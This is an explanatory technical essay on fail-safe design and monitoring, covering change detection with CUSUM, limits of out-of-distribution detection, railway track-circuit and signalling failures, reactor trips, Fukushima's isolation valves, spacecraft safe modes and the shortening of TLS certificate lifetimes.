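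These saves are good evidence that an automatic fallback can work in a real emergency, even when the person in charge is unconscious. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, but this figure is an estimate of what the system could do. The saves also provide little evidence about neural networks, because a poor network might need rescuing constantly, while a trained pilot rarely does.

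The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. They feared that pilots would switch off a system that interrupted them without reason, and one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably be enough. To find out when a pull-up stops being a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they chose to count a manoeuvre as nuisance-free if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

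Auto GCAS also does not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system fails open, leaving the pilot in control, which makes sense because the pilot can usually fly the aircraft. A driverless car has no pilot to take over, so its designers cannot simply copy this rule.

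### How long a change takes to notice

A decision module can measure distance and speed directly, but not whether the delivery robot's obstacle model still suits the streets. It has to infer that from statistics, such as the size of the model's errors, and collecting enough data takes time.

The British statistician E. S. Page published a standard test for this problem in 1954, called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Suppose a monitor receives a number *x*<sub>n</sub> at each step, such as the model's error in judging the distance to a kerb. Let *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) be the probability of a value before the change and *p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) its probability afterwards. The monitor keeps a score:

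*S*<sub>n</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>n−1</sub> + ln[*p*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>n</sub>)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>n</sub>)]).

Each observation raises the score if it fits the changed world better than the old one, and lowers it, though never below zero, if it fits the old world better. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *h*. Before a change, the score keeps falling back to zero. After a change, it climbs by an average amount *I* per observation, which statisticians call the information in each observation.

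A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. As a rule of thumb, there are *e*<sup>*h*</sup> observations between false alarms, and the monitor needs *h*/*I* observations to notice a change. For one false alarm in 10,000 observations, *h* is ln 10,000, or 9.21. If the errors follow a bell curve and their average shifts by δ standard deviations, *I* equals δ²/2. This gives the following delays.

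| Shift in the average | Information per observation | Observations needed | At one observation a second | At one a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 0.125 | 74 | 74 seconds | Two and a half months |
| A tenth of a standard deviation | 0.005 | 1,840 | 31 minutes | Five years |

A shift one fifth as large takes 25 times as long to notice. The rule of thumb overestimates how often false alarms occur, so an engineer using a more exact formula could lower the threshold and cut the delays to about 50 and 600 observations. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, no test can have a substantially shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM at the same rate of false alarms. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM's worst-case delay is the shortest possible for a given rate of false alarms.

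Reducing false alarms, by contrast, adds little delay. At ten observations a second, one false alarm per 10,000 observations means one every 17 minutes, which no operator would tolerate. Cutting that to one a month would make false alarms about 2,600 times rarer, but would increase the delay for the larger shift only from 74 observations to 137, or from about 7 seconds to 14.

That calculation treats the observations as independent, but camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are not. If the robot misjudges a kerb in one image, it will probably misjudge it in the next. Ten images may contain little more information than one, so the monitor will be slower than calculated or raise more false alarms. The optimality proofs also assume the engineer knows what the errors will look like after the change. In practice the engineer has to guess, and a monitor tuned for a large shift may be slow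 to detect a small one.

The delay gets longer when people have to supply the correct answers. Suppose people review 50 of the robot's detections a day and their verdicts arrive two weeks later. The monitor would need about 15 days to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, and about 51 days to detect a shift of a tenth. An attacker who knows this can change the inputs slowly enough to stay below the threshold.

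The monitor can avoid the wait by tracking the inputs instead of the errors. If it tracked the average brightness of the camera image, for example, it would detect snow almost immediately. However, it could also react to changes in brightness that don't harm the model, and it would miss failures that don't involve brightness, such as those caused by a new kind of scooter on the pavements.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

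Another option, called out-of-distribution detection, is to judge each image on its own and flag those that look unfamiliar. The detector learns only from familiar images, since nobody can collect examples of everything that might turn up later.

Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in general, and Fang, Li and Liu (2024) developed the theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. "Learnable" here means that, given enough training data, a method comes close to the best detector of its type, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

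A made-up case shows why that is too much to ask. Two cities have identical summer footage, in which the few white patches are all sheets of paper. Winter brings white snow to one city and only dark slush to the other. The best detector for the first city flags most white patches, and the best one for the second ignores them. A method given only summer footage, however much, will produce the same detector for both cities, so in at least one city that detector must be worse than the best one.

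This example is difficult because familiar and unfamiliar images can look alike. A type of detector is learnable only if a single detector of that type can do as well as the type allows on familiar and unfamiliar inputs at the same time. Even when the two kinds of input never overlap, many common types of detector can't be learned if there are infinitely many possible inputs. The task is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite, the two kinds never overlap, and the detector is flexible enough to draw any boundary between them. Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice.

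*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform learning, in which one amount of training data is enough for every case, from non-uniform learning, in which the amount may depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform definition, and the paper gives algorithms for the learnable cases. However, a designer who does not know which case applies still cannot tell when there is enough training data.

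Garov and Chaudhuri also note that detectors work reasonably well in practice, which is compatible with the theorems. But a designer cannot honestly promise a monitor that will catch everything new. It is more realistic to name particular changes, such as snow, darkness or a dirty lens, and test the monitor on each.

### When to use a clock

An expiry date is useful for changes that a monitor would detect too late. In the example with 50 reviews a day, the monitor takes about 51 days to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. If a shift of that size could cause an accident within a month, the obstacle model's approval should expire in less than a month, even if nothing looks wrong.

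But expiry only forces a new test, and that test must gather data faster than the monitor did. To have a 90% chance of detecting that small shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the testers need about 860 labelled cases. Collecting them at 50 a day would take 17 days, and the verdicts would take another two weeks. The company would have to pay for more reviewers during the test, or renew the approval without knowing much more than before.

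The monitor is far better than the clock for a large, sudden change. If snow fell on the first day of a 30-day approval, a robot relying only on the clock could keep driving through it for the remaining 29 days. With one independent reading per second, CUSUM would detect a shift of half a standard deviation in just over a minute.

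## Accident reports and operating records from railways, nuclear plants and spacecraft

Calculations of how fast a monitor detects a change assume that the monitor works. Railway engineers learned in the 1870s not to assume this. In 1870 the American engineer William Robinson demonstrated an automatic signal in which a train switched on the current that set the signal to stop. If a wire broke or the battery ran down, the signal showed a clear track even with a train on it. In 1872 Robinson reversed the arrangement, so that the signal showed a clear track only while current flowed and otherwise showed stop. Railways still use his design, the closed track circuit.

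### Track circuits and interlocking

Engineers divide a railway line into electrically insulated sections. A battery at one end of each section sends a small current along one rail. At the other end, the current passes through the coil of a relay, a switch worked by a magnet, and returns along the other rail. While the current flows, the coil holds up a metal arm, which lets the signal show green. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and the current takes this easier path instead of passing through the relay. The arm drops and the signal turns red.

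A broken wire, a dead battery or, in most cases, a broken rail also makes the arm drop. Trains then stop even if the section is empty, and nobody has to predict which part will break. The circuit reacts to any wire laid across the rails as it would to a train. British train crews carry such a wire to protect a blocked line after an accident, and a saboteur could use one to stop trains needlessly.

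A green signal also requires the points, the movable rails at a junction, to be set correctly. An interlocking prevents the signaller from clearing a signal until the points are set and no conflicting route is open. In mechanical interlockings, which John Saxby patented in 1856, steel bars attached to the signaller's levers block one another. Modern interlockings do this with software.

If the signaller changes a green signal back to red, the interlocking keeps the points locked until an approaching train has had time to stop. It does this because the signaller can't tell whether the train was already too close to stop at the signal when it changed. Gray and Cheriton's file server waits for a lease to end for the same reason.

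Railway engineers call a fault that leaves the system safe a right-side failure, even if it stops trains needlessly. A fault that creates danger, such as a green signal in front of an occupied section, is a wrong-side failure. The closed track circuit turns most faults into right-side failures, but it protects only against a loss of current. Current from the wrong source can keep the relay energized while a train is in the section. In 1988 a stray wire near Clapham Junction in London caused a false green signal, and the resulting collision killed 35 people. Rust or fallen leaves can have a similar effect by insulating the wheels from the rails.

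### The Fort Totten collision

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the driver of the moving train. In *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the US National Transportation Safety Board traced the cause to a track circuit.

The Metro's track circuits used a coded audio signal instead of a steady current. A transmitter fed the signal into the rails at one end of a section, and a receiver at the other end raised the relay if the signal arrived with the right strength and pattern. Five days before the collision, a crew replaced the part that connected one transmitter to the rails, and had to increase the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to get the circuit working. At that setting, the transmitter also produced stray pulses, which reached the receiver through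 the metal equipment rack. The pulses resembled the proper signal closely enough to keep the relay raised whether or not a train was in the section. In later tests, the circuit worked correctly at 30% and at 60%.

For five days the circuit failed to detect nearly all trains, but there is no record that any driver reported a problem. The control system sent speed commands only to sections that registered as occupied, and a train that received no command had to treat its speed limit as zero. Each undetected train therefore began to slow in the faulty section, but its momentum carried it into the next one, where a working circuit detected it and the commands resumed.

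On the day of the collision, train 214 was permitted to travel at 45 miles per hour but entered the section at about 25 because its driver was following another train closely. The zero speed limit, meant as a fail-safe, then stopped the train entirely within the section, where the control system could not detect it. Train 112, which had stopped behind it, then received a command to travel at 55 miles per hour. Its driver applied the emergency brake, but the stopped train had come into view too late.

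Stopping was safe for train 214 only if the train behind it also stopped. The circuit in each section was supposed to ensure this, but the fault that stopped train 214 also allowed the following train to proceed.

The control centre had a runtime monitor for its track circuits, but it raised about 8,000 alarms a week. About 5,000 were for track sections that appeared occupied when no train was there, and 3,000 were for sections that appeared empty when they should have been occupied. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits caused most of the alarms. The Metro classed the alarms as minor, and the software deleted any that nobody acknowledged within a minute. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have expected the controllers to notice the danger.

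A train cannot vanish from the middle of a line, so software that compared each track section's current reading with the one from a few seconds earlier could have detected the fault. The program that set train speeds used only the current readings. After the collision, the NTSB urged the Metro to analyse the readings as they arrived and to raise an alert whenever a train disappeared from them.

Maintenance did not reveal the fault either. To test a circuit, technicians lay a wire across the rails in place of a train's axle. In the routine test, they placed one wire ten feet from the transmitter, where the faulty circuit still responded. When investigators put the wire in the middle of the section, the circuit failed to detect it. The Metro had introduced a more thorough test after two near-collisions at another station in 2005, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed knew about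 it.

The circuit involved in 2005 had been failing to detect trains since at least 1988, the first year with data. The wrong-side failure had recurred for at least 17 years before it nearly caused a collision, which is a reason to distrust a clean accident record. Direct testing gives a better idea of how common such faults are. In late 2009 technicians tested 1,482 of the Metro's circuits and found stray pulses like those at Fort Totten in 82, including eight where the pulses were strong enough to need correction.

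### Missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

At Fort Totten, a false signal took the place of a missing one. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes an incident in Wales in which safety data went missing and trains kept running without it.

The line has no trackside signals. A control computer radios each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel along a stretch of line, and the speed limits for that stretch. The computer stored permanent limits in memory that survived a restart, but it lost temporary limits at every restart, so a second computer had to send them again.

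At about 11 p.m. on 19 October 2017, the control computer detected a conflict between movement authorities and restarted. This was its programmed safe response and happened ten to twelve times a year. But the part of the second computer's program that sent the seven temporary limits had failed, probably because of a corrupted database, so none of them reached the control computer.

As a check on this step, the control computer was designed to give trains no permission to move after a restart until a signaller had compared the limits on a screen with a printed list and clicked a button. But the screen relied on the same part of the program that had failed, so it kept showing data from before the restart, with green flags indicating that every limit was in force. The signallers saw no sign of a fault and allowed trains to run. An error message had appeared briefly on another terminal, in an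 equipment room where nobody normally worked.

Three trains used the line the next morning without any report of a problem. At about 10:02 a fourth travelled at 80 kilometres per hour through a section with a temporary limit of 30, and its driver then reported that his display was wrong. No accident resulted. The limit was meant to give people at a level crossing enough time to see a train coming and get across. A stretch of visible track that gives ten seconds' warning at 30 kilometres per hour gives less than four at 80.

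The control computer behaved as though there were no temporary restrictions because each temporary limit was an exception to the permanent one. If the exceptions failed to load, the list was empty, just as it would be on a day with no exceptions, so the computer applied the permanent limits. Robinson's first signal had the same weakness, because a lack of current indicated a clear track.

A safer design would distinguish an empty list from a missing one. The second computer could send a numbered message after each restart, such as "list 212: seven limits" or "list 213: no limits", and the control computer could hold every train to a low speed until a complete list arrived. The signallers' check was supposed to provide this kind of confirmation, but it could only do so if it was independent of the upload.

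The manufacturer had already solved the problem on a French high-speed line by moving the temporary limits into memory that survived a restart, so that track workers would not have to check them after each restart. It considered the change unnecessary in Wales because the signallers there were checking the limits.

It would be easy to make the same mistake with a software agent. If the agent downloads a list of forbidden actions when it starts and treats an empty reply as permission to do anything, it will have the fewest restrictions when the server that holds the list is broken. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults would prevent this by using a list of permitted actions instead.

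The Cambrian record also shows how hard it is to count successes afterwards. If the computer had restarted at the same rate since the system opened in 2011, there would have been about 70 restarts before this one. It isn't safe to infer that the limits loaded correctly each time, because the screen would have looked normal after an earlier failure too, and there were no complaints about three of the four trains that morning. Simon French, the chief inspector of rail accidents, commented in RAIB's summary that "digital railways need to detect when they have failed and report this".

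### How a reactor trips

Nuclear engineers apply Robinson's principle to the emergency shutdown, or trip, of a reactor. In a pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core for as long as the protection system supplies power. If the protection system cuts the power, or the power fails, the rods fall in and end the chain reaction within seconds. In a boiling water reactor, the rods enter from below, and electricity holds back the stored pressure that drives them in.

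Many nuclear plants measure each important quantity through four separate channels and shut the reactor down when any two indicate danger, because a reactor that shut down whenever one sensor failed would do so too often. A channel that loses power counts as indicating danger.

Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. The system fails to trip only if at least three channels miss the danger, which has a probability of

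4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004,

or four in a million. A needless trip requires at least two false alarms at once, which has a probability of about six in 10,000. If one channel were enough to trip the reactor, that figure would be nearly 4%.

This arithmetic assumes that the channels fail independently. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that a single mistake disables all four, such as calibrating them against the same faulty instrument, that risk is 25 times the calculated one. Voting among four copies of the delivery robot's obstacle model would likewise achieve little, because all four would misjudge the same snowy street.

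The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets minimum requirements for water-cooled reactors in its General Design Criteria. Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe state if it loses power, is disconnected, or is exposed to fire, steam or water. Designers may choose another state only if they demonstrate that it is acceptable on some other defined basis. The criterion leaves them to work out which state is safe, which can depend on what else has failed.

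### The isolation valves at Fukushima Daiichi

When the earthquake struck Japan at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, the reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, according to TEPCO, the plant's operator. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, at first about 6% of full power, and it can melt if nothing removes that heat.

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers for this purpose. Steam from the reactor passes through tubes in a tank of cool water, condenses, and runs back to the reactor by gravity, without a pump. According to the American Nuclear Society, such tanks hold enough water for about eight hours.

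The pipes to the condensers passed through the wall of the containment, the strong vessel around the reactor. If a pipe burst outside the wall, radioactive steam would escape, so instruments monitored the pipes and closed their valves if they detected a break. The designers made this system fail closed, so if the detection circuit lost power, it sent the same signal as it would for a burst pipe.

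Other valves had already closed on loss of power that afternoon, without causing harm. The event log of the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, shows that the valves on the main steam pipes failed closed at 14:48, after the earthquake cut off outside power. This ended the reactor's normal cooling, but four minutes later the isolation condensers took over.

The tsunami arrived less than an hour after the earthquake and flooded the plant's electrical equipment. Unit 1 lost its generators and then its batteries, and losing battery power triggered the signal to close the condenser valves. The valves evidently had enough power left to close, but soon had none to reopen. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that they closed almost completely and that the condensers did not work after that. The chapter *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the design "fail-dangerous"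 in that situation.

Some battery power returned for a while that evening, and the control room's lamps showed that two valves on the first condenser were closed. One normally stays open, which suggests the automatic signal had closed it. TEPCO reports that an operator opened both at 18:18 and saw steam, a sign that the condenser was working. The steam soon stopped, and at 18:25 the operator closed one valve again, suspecting that two others inside the containment had shut or that the condenser had lost its water. The second condenser had been idle since 15:03, and its tank turned out to be about 80% full, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems.

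Cooling stopped partly because of the automatic signal and partly because the operators had closed one of the first condenser's valves by hand shortly before the tsunami. They had been turning that condenser on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. Even without the signal, they would have needed power to reopen the valve. The fuel in unit 1 melted, and a hydrogen explosion wrecked the building the next day.

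Closing the valves was the right response to a burst pipe as long as the reactor had another way to cool, but with the pipes intact and all other cooling lost, the valves needed to be open. Valves designed to hold their position during a power failure would have kept an operating condenser running, but they might also have let radioactive steam escape if an earthquake had broken a pipe and cut the power at the same time.

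The detection circuit made this choice harder by sending the same signal for a burst pipe and for a detector without power, which may call for different responses. For a detector without power, a designer could make the response depend on whether the reactor still has other cooling, although the equipment that checks this would need a power supply that survives the flood.

### Spacecraft safe modes

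Accident reports can trace a cause down to the power setting of one transmitter at Fort Totten. But investigators write these reports after something has gone wrong, so they rarely count how often a relay or a control rod dropped as intended and prevented an accident. Without that count, four failures could come from a design that has worked a million times or only 40 times. Spacecraft operators keep a more complete record because each use of a safe mode interrupts the mission, even when the safe mode works.

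When a spacecraft's computer detects a serious fault, it typically stops scientific work, switches off nonessential equipment, turns the solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. Many spacecraft also enter safe mode if no command has arrived from Earth for a set time. Like a heartbeat check in software, this rule covers cases where the receiver has broken and the computer has not otherwise detected it.

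Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) describe a database of 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, an average of about 11 per spacecraft. Imken and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had analysed the database earlier. It starts with Galileo, launched in 1989, and records what caused each event and how the spacecraft recovered. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019) puts the likelihood of a spacecraft entering safe mode within 200 days at 60%. At a constant rate, that would be one event about every seven months.

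A spacecraft can take from a few hours to several weeks to recover from safe mode. Controllers have to restore contact, download diagnostic data and switch the equipment back on in the right order. The delay matters most for spacecraft with efficient but weak engines, which have to run for weeks or months at a time. If each recovery took three days, a spacecraft that needed to thrust for a year would lose about five days to safe mode. Mission planners can allow for this loss because they have figures for how often safe mode occurs and how long it lasts.

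Repeated safe-mode events over a long mission show that many spacecraft recover and return to work. SatNews' *NASA’s Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025) reports one such case, during Juno's 71st close approach to Jupiter. A count of safe-mode entries does not show how many were necessary, since a false alarm can also trigger safe mode. It also leaves out faults that never triggered safe mode.

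Sometimes a spacecraft can't return to full operation, and its controllers have to find a way to run it with reduced service. NASA's SORCE satellite, which measured sunlight from Earth orbit, had a failing battery that could no longer power it through the night side of each orbit. After a six-month recovery effort, its controllers had it switch off all non-essential equipment when it entered Earth's shadow and switch it on again at sunrise. In March 2014 it resumed daily measurements of the Sun.

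Waiting for instructions is a poor fallback when a spacecraft has only one chance to do its job. New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto, when a message to Earth and back took about nine hours. Its controllers restored it in time. For the flyby, they had programmed the computer to deal with a fault and resume its planned observations instead of entering safe mode, because the spacecraft would have been far past Pluto by the time they could help.

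A safe mode can also destroy a spacecraft. In November 2006, Mars Global Surveyor had trouble with a solar panel and turned to its emergency position, which exposed one of its batteries to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and the software, which treated overheating as a sign of overcharging, stopped charging it. Both batteries ran down. Five months earlier, controllers had sent an update to the wrong memory address and corrupted the settings for pointing the antenna at Earth in an emergency. The spacecraft had worked normally in the meantime because it used those settings only in safe mode.

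## Measurements of certificate expiry on the web

Every secure website has a certificate that expires on a set date. Public logs hold billions of these certificates, a far larger record of expiry than the few hundred safe-mode events that spacecraft operators have recorded.

A web certificate is a dated statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a domain such as example.com. The site's owner creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key on the server and sends the public key to an issuer, an organisation whose signature browsers accept. The issuer asks the owner to put a random number on the website or in the domain's network records. If the number appears there, the owner evidently controls the domain, so the issuer signs a certificate containing the domain name, the public key, a start date and an end date.

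When someone visits the site, the server presents this certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The browser checks the signature, the name and the dates, but does not repeat the issuer's test, which may be months old. It relies on that test much as Gray and Cheriton's workstation relied on its leased copy of a file. On the web, however, an owner can sell a domain while a certificate for it is still valid.

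### Valid keys in the wrong hands

In *Stale TLS Certificates*, Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) measured how often the wrong party holds a working key for a certificate used in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. They looked for three events: a private key leaks, a domain gets a new owner, or a site leaves the hosting company that managed its certificate and still holds the key. Selling a domain and changing hosts are ordinary business, so many certificates go stale without any attack or mistake.

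In *Short-lived Certificates Reduce the Risk of Website Impersonation*, Ma gives the example of a fraudster who buys a domain, obtains a one-year certificate and immediately sells the domain. The fraudster can then impersonate the new owner's site for the rest of the year. Some registrars refund returned domains, which would make the scheme almost free.

The researchers collected 5 billion certificates from 117 public logs and compared them with other records. To find leaked keys, they downloaded the issuers' lists of revoked certificates every day for six months. To find domains with new owners, they searched 4 billion .com and .net registration records for domains that had been re-registered while a certificate was still valid. They also checked domains' network records daily for three months to see which had left Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites.

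| Event | Period | New stale certificates per day | Registered domains affected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked key | October 2021 to May 2023 | 493 | 347 |
| New owner | April 2013 to July 2021 | 2,593 | 1,214 |
| Departure from Cloudflare | August to October 2022 | 9,495 | 7,722 |

The counts for new owners and departures are probably far too low, because the method missed domains that passed directly from one owner to another, and Cloudflare was the only hosting company whose certificates the researchers could easily recognise. The count for leaked keys is less typical, because a single breach at the issuer GoDaddy in 2021 accounts for over 65% of it. The abstract's total of more than 15,000 domains a day does not match any sum of the detailed counts.

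These figures measure the opportunity to misuse stale certificates. The researchers had no data on whether anyone did so, and an attacker would also need to intercept traffic between a visitor and the site. In a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed owners, they linked about 1% to malware or malicious web addresses at a time when the earlier owner held the certificate.

### What a 90-day limit would change

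At the time of the study, a certificate could last up to 398 days. Ma and colleagues kept each certificate's start date, capped its lifetime at 90 days, and calculated what would change. A shorter lifetime affects both the number of stale certificates and how long they stay stale, and the two effects can differ greatly in size.

Suppose a 398-day certificate's key leaks on day 8. Under a 90-day limit, the certificate still goes stale, but for 82 days instead of 390, so the number of stale certificates stays the same and the stale time falls by 79%. If the owner instead sells the domain on day 200, the 90-day certificate has already expired, so it never goes stale.

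| Event | Fewer stale certificates | Less stale time |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked key | 1% | 75.2% |
| New owner | 56% | 86.7% |
| Departure from Cloudflare | 49.5% | 75.3% |

The 75% in the paper's abstract refers to stale time. The introduction disagrees with the detailed results, giving a reduction of 42–70% in the number of stale certificates and 29–67% in stale time. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the introduction's ranges may be left over from an earlier draft. Slides by Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2024), also titled *Stale TLS Certificates*, give 1–56% for the number and 75% for the time, so those are the figures to rely on. A 45-day limit would cut stale time by 90% to 98%.

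The simulation assumes that the wrong person cannot renew a certificate, so it leaves out cases that the rules then allowed. An issuer could reuse a domain check for 398 days. A former owner might get a new certificate on the last of those days without passing another check, and keep it for 398 more. That certificate could expire 796 days after the only check behind it.

### Revocation and soft fail

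Issuers can also revoke certificates. Traditionally, the browser asks the issuer's server whether a certificate has been revoked. If the browser gets no answer, it may fail open and load the page ("soft fail") or fail closed and refuse to load it ("hard fail").

Suppose a thief with a bank's stolen private key sets up a false Wi-Fi hotspot at an airport. A customer's browser connects to the thief's copy of the bank's site and sends the certificate's issuer a query to check whether the certificate has been revoked. The hotspot discards the query, and under soft fail the browser loads the false page when no answer arrives. An attacker has to be between the victim and the site to use the stolen key, and can usually block the revocation check from there. Soft fail therefore usually gives no protection against the attacker whom revocation is supposed to stop.

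Hard fail would remove this weakness, but would make a site unreachable whenever the browser could not reach the issuer's server. An expiry date avoids both problems because it is part of the certificate, so the browser needs only a clock to check it. According to Ma and colleagues, Chrome and Edge did not check ordinary certificates for revocation in 2023, and Firefox and Safari often used soft fail.

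Browser makers can also collect revocations and send them to every browser in advance, so browsers don't have to look up a certificate's status when they connect. This method was seriously tested in October 2026. The website *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) describes the compromise of eight private keys belonging to the issuer eMudhra, any of which would have let an attacker impersonate any website. Firefox and Chrome blocked the affected certificates on 17 October, the day the browser makers received proof. Apple devices followed on 19 October and Microsoft devices on 20 October.

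Many other programs don't check for revocation and needed a software update. Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026) quotes an analyst who lists Java software, container images and security appliances among the systems that keep their own lists of trusted certificate issuers. AI agents usually reach web services through software libraries rather than a browser, so they may be among the last to detect a revocation.

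Issuers can also fail to revoke certificates on time. In Mozilla's *GoDaddy* incident thread from October 2026, GoDaddy reported that 404,607 certificates did not match its published policies, so it had to revoke them within five days. By the deadline it had revoked 170,566 of them (42%) and was still helping customers, including health and financial services, replace their certificates before revoking the old ones. Ahmed (2026), in *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors*, lists some Gibraltar government websites among those affected.

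### From 398 days to 47

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers set common rules, voted to shorten certificate lifetimes in steps. The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. The period in which an issuer can reuse a domain check shrinks on the same dates, eventually to 10 days. In 2029 a certificate will be valid for at most 57 days after the domain check behind it, down from 796. The shorter reuse period accounts for more than half of that reduction.

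CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives several reasons for shortening certificate lifetimes. A certificate records facts as they stood on the day of issue, so it becomes less reliable over time. The ballot cites the study by Ma and colleagues on this point. Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage from certificates that issuers should never have signed, and speed up the replacement of weak cryptography. The Forum considers revocation too slow and unreliable to depend on, but calls the enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable".

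Twenty-five issuers voted in favour, none against, and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. The vote is weaker evidence of the issuers' opinion than it looks, because browser makers began enforcing the 398-day limit themselves in 2020 and could probably have imposed this one too.

Some certificates already have much shorter lifetimes. McPherrin (2026) announced in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that anyone could get a certificate valid for 160 hours, just over six days, from the nonprofit issuer Let's Encrypt. Google's certificate service also issues short-lived certificates. Let's Encrypt requires the six-day version for certificates that name a numerical internet address instead of a domain, because such addresses change hands more often. The Forum's rules exempt short-lived certificates from the duty to revoke, which makes sense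 because an issuer may take five days to revoke a certificate, nearly as long as a six-day certificate lasts.

Six-day certificates remain optional. In July 2026, the vast majority of Let's Encrypt certificates still lasted 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. That lifetime is due to fall to 64 days from 10 February 2027 and 45 days from 16 February 2028, according to heise's *Web PKI*.

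### Outages caused by expiry

Expiry also stops certificates that are still accurate. At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to mobile networks. The software failed, which affected all 25 million direct customers of the British network O2. The outage lasted almost 23 hours, according to the British regulator Ofcom's report *O2 network outage* (2019). Sandle (2018), in *Ericsson sorry for software glitch that hits mobile services*, reported that SoftBank in Japan lost service the same day.

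Ericsson's programmers had written the certificate into the code, and nobody had told O2 it was there. Engineers took about 12 hours to find a fix. Ofcom decided O2 could not feasibly have prevented the failure, because its tests of new software were not designed to find such an error. A test with the clock set forward a year or two might have revealed the error.

Neither Ofcom nor Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) mentions any problem with the certificate except its expiry date. The expiry caused a trip, and the system had no fallback. In the delivery robot's table, this would correspond to a completed rule for loss of validity with a blank response.

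Similar failures continue, though the reports offer limited evidence. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) describes a Microsoft 365 outage on 31 August 2026. Microsoft confirmed the outage, but the blog inferred from error messages that a certificate had expired. On 17 October the internet company No-IP announced that the certificate for its email service, which another company helps to run, had expired. 12happy's *Certificate renewed but still expired?* (2026) discusses a failure of British Airways' in-flight Wi-Fi on 30 November. One theory is that somebody renewed the certificate a month earlier but the server never loaded the new file, though nobody outside the airline knows the cause.

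A handful of cases cannot show how often certificates expire by accident, or whether shorter lifetimes make it more common. Outages are also hard to weigh against the benefit of fewer stale keys, because an outage is visible at once and hurts the site's operator, whereas impersonation hurts visitors and may go unnoticed. Ivan Ristić argued in the Feisty Duck newsletter that very short-lived certificates would bring no practical benefit to most sites, because nobody is going to attack those sites. That seems right for a typical small site, but a bank should probably decide differently.

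### Time to repair a failed renewal

Let's Encrypt advises site owners to renew a certificate after about two thirds of its lifetime, which leaves the last third to fix the problem if the renewal fails.

| Lifetime | Renewals per year | Time left for repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 1.4 | 133 days |
| 200 days | 2.7 | 67 days |
| 90 days | 6 | 30 days |
| 47 days | 12 | 16 days |
| 160 hours | 82 | 53 hours |

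Sixteen days is enough for a person to notice an alert, come back from a short holiday and fix the problem, but 53 hours may not be. If the renewal of a six-day certificate fails at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the certificate expires at about 11:20 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns to the office.

More frequent renewals also create more chances to fail. If each renewal had the same chance of an unrepaired failure as before, shortening certificate lifetimes from 398 days to 47 would cause about eight and a half times as many outages, and shortening them to 160 hours would cause about 60 times as many. Sites can avoid this only by making renewal more reliable, which in practice means automating it.

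The repair time is the lifetime minus the interval between renewals, so it need not shrink as fast as the lifetime. Ristić suggested renewing six-day certificates every day. That would leave 136 hours for repairs, more than twice what the usual schedule leaves, but the issuer would handle over four times as many requests.

Automated renewal can also rely on outdated assumptions. Some programs renew certificates after a fixed 60 days, which suits a 90-day certificate. A participant in *New lifespan is going to be 47 days instead of 90*, a discussion on the Let's Encrypt forum, pointed out that such a program would leave a 47-day certificate expired for 13 days. Another thread, *Why the intermediate jump to 64 day certs*, explains the step to 64-day certificates as extra time for owners to replace these programs. A newer feature lets the issuer tell the program when to renew, so the program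 does not need a fixed waiting period.

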